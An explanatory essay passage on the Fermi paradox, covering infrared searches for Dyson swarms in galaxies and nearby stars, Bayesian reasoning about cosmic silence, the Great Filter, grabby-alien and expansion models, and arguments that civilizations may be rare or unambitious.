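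Falling birth rates could turn growth into decline. At 1.5 children per woman, the population would eventually shrink by about 1.1% a year, so total energy use would fall unless each person used at least 1.1% more every year. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie treats falling fertility as a risk to long-term energy demand.

### Groups that keep growing

World averages can hide small groups that behave differently. The Amish, a Christian community in North America with large families, number about 400,000, and their population has doubled roughly every twenty years. At that rate, there would be 8 billion of them in less than 300 years. By the selection argument, a few groups like this could eventually outnumber everyone else, even if most people kept having one child or none.

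The argument works only if the children keep their parents' habits. If enough of them leave the group or have smaller families, its share of the population stops growing. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found fertility falling among rich and poor, in conservative and liberal societies, and across religions, so at present the habit of small families seems to be spreading faster than large families can multiply. But effective contraception has existed for only a few generations, so selection has had very little time to act. A group as small as the Amish would also barely affect national figures.

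Even if such a group did take over, it might not expand into space. The Amish limit the technology they use, so a world full of them might need little energy and launch no spacecraft. To reach the stars this way, people would have to want both large families and starships, and pass on both wishes to their children. If that combination is rare on other planets too, many civilizations may stop growing before they leave their home planet, which is one possible explanation for why we have seen no signs of them.

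## The search for civilizations that consume stars and galaxies

If Tipler is right about what intelligent beings do, their galaxy's stars should fade as life encloses them or takes them apart, and the galaxy should glow with heat. Astronomers have looked for these signs in well over 100,000 galaxies and around several million nearby stars, without a confirmed case. This result fits Tipler's view, because he expects the nearest other intelligent species to be about 10 billion light years away, but it also fits the view that intelligent beings are common and want very little.

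### Why a captured star still glows

In 1960, Dyson worked out how to look for a civilization that isn't trying to communicate. Nearly all the starlight it uses ends up as heat, which its machinery must give off to avoid melting. A swarm of solar collectors around a star would therefore absorb visible light and re-emit that energy as infrared. Astronomers call any such swarm a Dyson sphere, even though it isn't a solid shell. A complete one around the Sun, at the Earth's distance, would settle at about 390 kelvins, a little above the boiling point of water.

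The team behind the Ĝ search (short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology) keeps track of a civilization's energy with a simple balance:

$$\alpha + \epsilon = \gamma + \nu$$

Here $\alpha$ is the starlight the civilization captures, $\epsilon$ is energy from any other source, $\gamma$ is waste heat and $\nu$ is energy that leaves in some other form, such as radio beams. Each is measured as a fraction of the galaxy's total starlight. If a civilization runs entirely on starlight and emits only waste heat, $\gamma$ equals $\alpha$.

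Tipler's civilization would have an enormous $\epsilon$, because it annihilates matter. Annihilating the stars in a galaxy like ours would yield about $9 \times 10^{57}$ joules. A civilization that did this over a billion years would give off roughly 25,000 times as much energy as the stars do now, so it should be very easy to notice. A civilization that took the stars apart and stored the matter until the universe was colder would be much harder to find, since its galaxy would fade without giving off much heat.

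### A hundred thousand galaxies

NASA's WISE space telescope mapped the whole sky in infrared in 2010. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) used its data to examine about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into heat. Fifty were bright enough in infrared that the figure could be over half, but these are probably dusty galaxies forming many stars.

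If the heat came from annihilated matter and the stars were still shining normally, a civilization could use up to 5.7 times as much energy as the stars give off without exceeding the same limit. At that rate, the stars of a galaxy like ours would last about 4 trillion years. The survey therefore rules out faster consumption in any of these galaxies, as long as the heat is emitted at wavelengths WISE could detect. Griffith and colleagues also checked 1,732 sources of radio waves from hydrogen gas for galaxies that had gone dark in visible light but were bright in infrared, and found none.

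Dust makes it hard to lower the limit, because it also absorbs starlight and gives off infrared. Radio telescopes can help, since galaxies that form many stars emit radio waves and infrared in a fairly fixed proportion, and waste heat would add only infrared. Chen and Garrett (2021), in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, applied this test to 16,367 sources and found four with too much infrared for their radio emission, two of them little studied.

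In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) studied only 129 galaxies, but more carefully. They modelled each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole at 24 wavelengths, from ultraviolet to infrared, and tested whether adding a Dyson swarm improved the fit. They checked the method on 1,419 test cases, which they made by adding simulated waste heat to the real measurements. In galaxies that had stopped forming stars, they could detect a swarm that captured just 4% to 5% of the starlight.

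A Dyson swarm was not needed to explain the light from any of the 129 real galaxies. In the quiet galaxies without a bright central black hole, a swarm could typically capture at most 0.3% of the starlight. Because the sample is small, up to 2.6% of all galaxies could still have swarms that capture a quarter of their light.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, reported a far lower figure, concluding that at most 0.016% of 19,617 galaxies could have a civilization turning 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 kelvins. But they had removed galaxies with the infrared colours of intense star formation or an active black hole, and Curtis and colleagues object that a galaxy with a real civilization might have those colours too. The calculation also leaves out nearly a thousand of the 19,617 because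 it counts only galaxies too faint in infrared to contain such a civilization. Any galaxy that did contain one would be among those left out, so the true limit must be weaker.

All these searches would miss a very cold civilization. In 2016 the astronomer Brian Lacki searched about three million galaxies for the extreme case, a completely enclosed galaxy radiating just above the temperature of the background radiation, and found none. His result does not rule out partial swarms at a few tens of kelvins, which might suit a civilization that followed Dyson's advice to think slowly and stay cold. Lacki later pointed out that a civilization planning for the long term might enclose only the dim red stars, which last longest, and leave the bright ones that produce most of a galaxy's light.

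Even a limit of 0.3% would allow a civilization in a galaxy like ours to use the output of about 90 million Suns. The searches are evidence against beings that want everything within reach, at least in the galaxies examined, but they provide no evidence against beings that want to live forever on the energy of a few stars.

### Seven candidate stars

In our galaxy, astronomers can look for swarms around single stars. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) started with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years. The team took the roughly 320,000 that WISE had detected at its two longest wavelengths and compared them with 220,745 models of a star partly covered by a swarm. Of these stars, 11,243 fitted a model well. Removing those that were in dusty clouds, seemed to be young or had weak infrared signals left 368. After looking at the images, the team rejected 328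 because another object overlapped the star and 33 for other faults, leaving seven.

The seven remaining stars were all red dwarfs, which are small and dim. Each seemed to give off more infrared than a red dwarf should, as it would if a swarm at 100 to 275 kelvins captured up to about 16% of its light.

WISE's images are blurry at these wavelengths, so a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star can look like part of it. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources within 5 arcseconds (1/720 of a degree) of three candidates, A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves, but matter falling into a giant black hole often does. Sharper images confirmed that the source near G was a black hole in a background galaxy.

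Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then checked whether the infrared came from the positions of the other stars. They found significant contamination for B and C and suggestive evidence for A, but no obvious problem with D, E or F. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed D and E with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, star D supplied only about 2% of the light that had seemed to come from it. F is now the only one of the seven with no sign of a background galaxy, but the archival check had found no obvious problem with D or E either.

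The original team estimated that about 1.2 stars in every 100,000 have a suitable galaxy almost directly behind them. They applied this rate to the roughly 200,000 stars with infrared detections and expected two or three such coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may have had infrared detections only because a galaxy behind them supplied the light. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 coincidences. That figure is too high, because many of these galaxies would have failed other tests, but it shows that a search this large can easily turn up a few impressive coincidences.

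### What silence can and can't tell us

Suppose we start with three equally likely hypotheses. Civilizations may be common and expanding, in which case we have a 90% chance of seeing one. They may be common but not expanding, or they may be rare, and in either of those cases we would certainly see nothing. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of seeing nothing, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

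| Hypothesis | Before looking | Chance of seeing nothing | After seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and expanding | 33.3% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Common but not expanding | 33.3% | 100% | 47.6% |
| Rare | 33.3% | 100% | 47.6% |

The first hypothesis falls to about 5%, and the other two remain equally likely. More silence would lower the first further but could never show which of the other two is right, because both predict it equally. We therefore can't learn from silence whether intelligent beings are rare or merely unambitious or, if they are rare, what the rare ones want.

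One can still doubt that the two deserve equal starting probabilities. If $N$ civilizations decide independently, and each has a probability $p$ of starting an expansion that we would notice, the chance that none of them does is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

With a million civilizations and a $p$ of one in 100,000, the chance of silence is about one in 22,000. The chance of silence reaches 5% only if $p$ falls to about three in a million. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other astronomers use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that require every civilization to behave alike.

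The decisions might not be independent, however. If travel between stars is much harder than it looks, every civilization will stay at home for the same reason. They would also all stay at home if intelligent beings always concluded that they had no use for another galaxy.

### The Great Filter

The failure to detect such civilizations limits only the product $pN$, so either $p$ or $N$ could be small. Hanson called whatever makes the product so small the Great Filter. Before dead matter can give rise to a civilization that spreads across galaxies, it has to produce life, complex cells, animals, intelligence and technology, and then the civilization has to survive and expand. At least one of these steps must be much less likely than it seems.

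If the improbable step is in our past, such as the origin of life, humanity has already been lucky and may have a long future. If it is still ahead, we should worry. Hanson concluded that finding independently evolved life elsewhere would probably be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and the improbable one is still ahead.

But a filter ahead of us need not be a catastrophe. A species that lives contentedly around one star for 10 billion years also fails to take over the galaxy. Hanson doubts that this could explain why we see no signs of other civilizations because, as in his colonization race, a few expanders would be enough to take over the galaxy.

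### How few expanders would fill the universe

Kipping calculated how rare expansion has to be across the whole universe. His model has three parameters: the rate $\lambda$ at which expansions begin in each galaxy, the speed $u$ at which they spread, and the earliest time at which one could begin. He calls a galaxy "infected" once something has spread through it and it no longer produces observers like us. The fraction of galaxies infected by now is

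$$f = 1 - e^{-k\lambda}$$

where $k$ depends on the speed and the starting time. If space were not expanding, $k$ would be roughly $\pi n u^3 T^4/3$, where $n$ is the number of galaxies per unit of volume and $T$ the time since expansions became possible.

If one galaxy in a million had produced a civilization that spread outward at a tenth of the speed of light, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, these civilizations would have filled half the universe by now, even allowing for cosmic expansion. If one galaxy in 100,000 had done so, they would have filled 99.9% of it. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough to fill half.

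The rate $\lambda$ depends on both how often civilizations arise and how often they expand. If every galaxy had produced a thousand civilizations, a rate of one expansion per million galaxies would mean that only one civilization in a billion had ever begun to expand. So if Kipping's limit holds, and civilizations that wish to take everything can act on that wish, then either civilizations are extremely rare or very few of them have that wish.

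The limit is less secure than it looks, because Kipping's only evidence is that we exist in an untouched region. Even if waves had filled 99.9% of the universe, anyone asking the question would have to live in the remaining 0.1%. Kipping accepts that our existence alone may therefore tell us very little about $f$.

Some philosophers also hold that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, a rule called the self-indication assumption. If civilizations and expansions become more common together, the number of observers is proportional to $\lambda e^{-k\lambda}$. That number is largest when expansion has filled about 63% of the universe, so by this rule our existence is evidence that expanders are fairly common. Kipping told Universe Today that he didn't have a good answer for this.

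### Expanders that arrive soon after their light

Infrared surveys add evidence that doesn't depend on this puzzle, but they are much better at detecting civilizations that expand slowly. Ignoring the expansion of space, if a civilization started spreading from a billion light years away at a tenth of the speed of light, we could see it for 9 billion years before it reached us. At half the speed of light we would have a billion years, and at 99% only about 10 million. At that speed, it would occupy 97% of the volume its light had reached, so very few observers would be in a position to see it.

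In 2021, Hanson and three colleagues published a model of "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there. They wanted to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early, when many stars will shine for trillions of years. They argue that grabby civilizations will soon have taken all the empty space, so a young civilization can only appear early.

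The first of the model's three parameters is the number of hard steps that life must complete to become grabby. Hanson had earlier explained hard steps with the example of a burglar who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick. He will almost certainly fail, but if he succeeds, the last three locks take about 12 to 14 minutes each, even though the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. Hard steps should therefore be spaced fairly evenly in the history of any planet that completes them, and the chance of completing $n$ of them by time $t$ grows in proportion to $t^n$. Earth's history suggests that $n$ is roughly six.

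The second parameter is how often grabby civilizations appear. The researchers estimated it by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical time for such civilizations to begin. The third is how fast they expand, which the researchers inferred from the fact that we see none. They concluded that grabby civilizations travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and could meet our descendants in 200 million to 2 billion years.

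The model explains how expanders could be common on the largest scales although none are visible. But the researchers used the empty sky to set the expanders' speed, so it can't also count as evidence for the model. The argument about hard steps is also disputed. Kipping left it out of his own model because, he notes, a 2025 paper by Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged it.

The model also does not imply that most intelligent beings want to expand. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect at least one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations become grabby. They take this as a sign that quiet civilizations are rare too. Someone who thinks very few civilizations want to expand could accept the same calculation and conclude that quiet ones are common.

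### Reasons to stay small

In 2009, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed the "sustainability solution" to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. They argued that rapid, exponential growth may be impossible to sustain. Civilizations that try it would use up their resources and collapse before they could fill a galaxy, and those that last would grow slowly or not at all. On this view, the silence rules out only civilizations that keep growing exponentially.

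The argument that civilizations can't sustain rapid growth works well against anyone who extends humanity's recent growth into the future, but slow growth alone can't explain why we see no sign of other civilizations. A civilization growing by only 0.0000025% a year would spread from one star system to a hundred billion in a billion years. For limits on growth to explain the lack of evidence, the civilizations that last would have to almost stop growing.

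A shortage on its home planet could also push a civilization outwards. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) argues that a species could avoid a single planet's waste-heat limit by moving its industry into space, perhaps without giving up sustainability. The sustainability solution is more convincing for civilizations that collapse before they can do this, or that do not want more energy.

A civilization could also spread without consuming much. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* describes a 2022 paper by the physicist Gregory Matloff on motives for sending self-reproducing probes. A dying civilization might want somebody to remember it. Others might want to watch young species, destroy possible threats or plant simple life in the oceans of sterile worlds.

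These would need little material, like the probes of Tipler's curious species, so they could have visited every star in a galaxy without changing its infrared glow. Matloff adds that small ones could be in our solar system now, because spacecraft have examined only two of the roughly 100 million objects in the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune.

### Why an empty sky may need no special explanation

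Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that the lack of evidence for other civilizations seems puzzling mainly because of how people use Drake's equation. The equation multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of planets on which life begins. People usually put in one best guess for each factor, even though some factors are uncertain by many powers of ten.

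They illustrated the mistake with nine factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations. The chance of having none is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2 with equal probability, the average is still 100, because a few combinations of factors give far more civilizations than that. But the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%, because a few small factors can make the product tiny.

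"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges based on the scientific literature and takes into account that we have not detected other civilizations. It puts the probability that we are alone in our galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. If these estimates are right, the lack of detections should not surprise us, and we don't need to assume that intelligent beings destroy themselves or choose not to spread.

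In the Bayesian example, this is a reason to give rarity a higher starting probability. If rarity starts at 60% and the other two possibilities at 20% each, the same silence raises the probability of rarity to 73% and of common but unambitious civilizations to 24%, and lowers that of common expanding ones to 2%. Rarity is still exactly three times as likely as a lack of ambition, as it was before the search.
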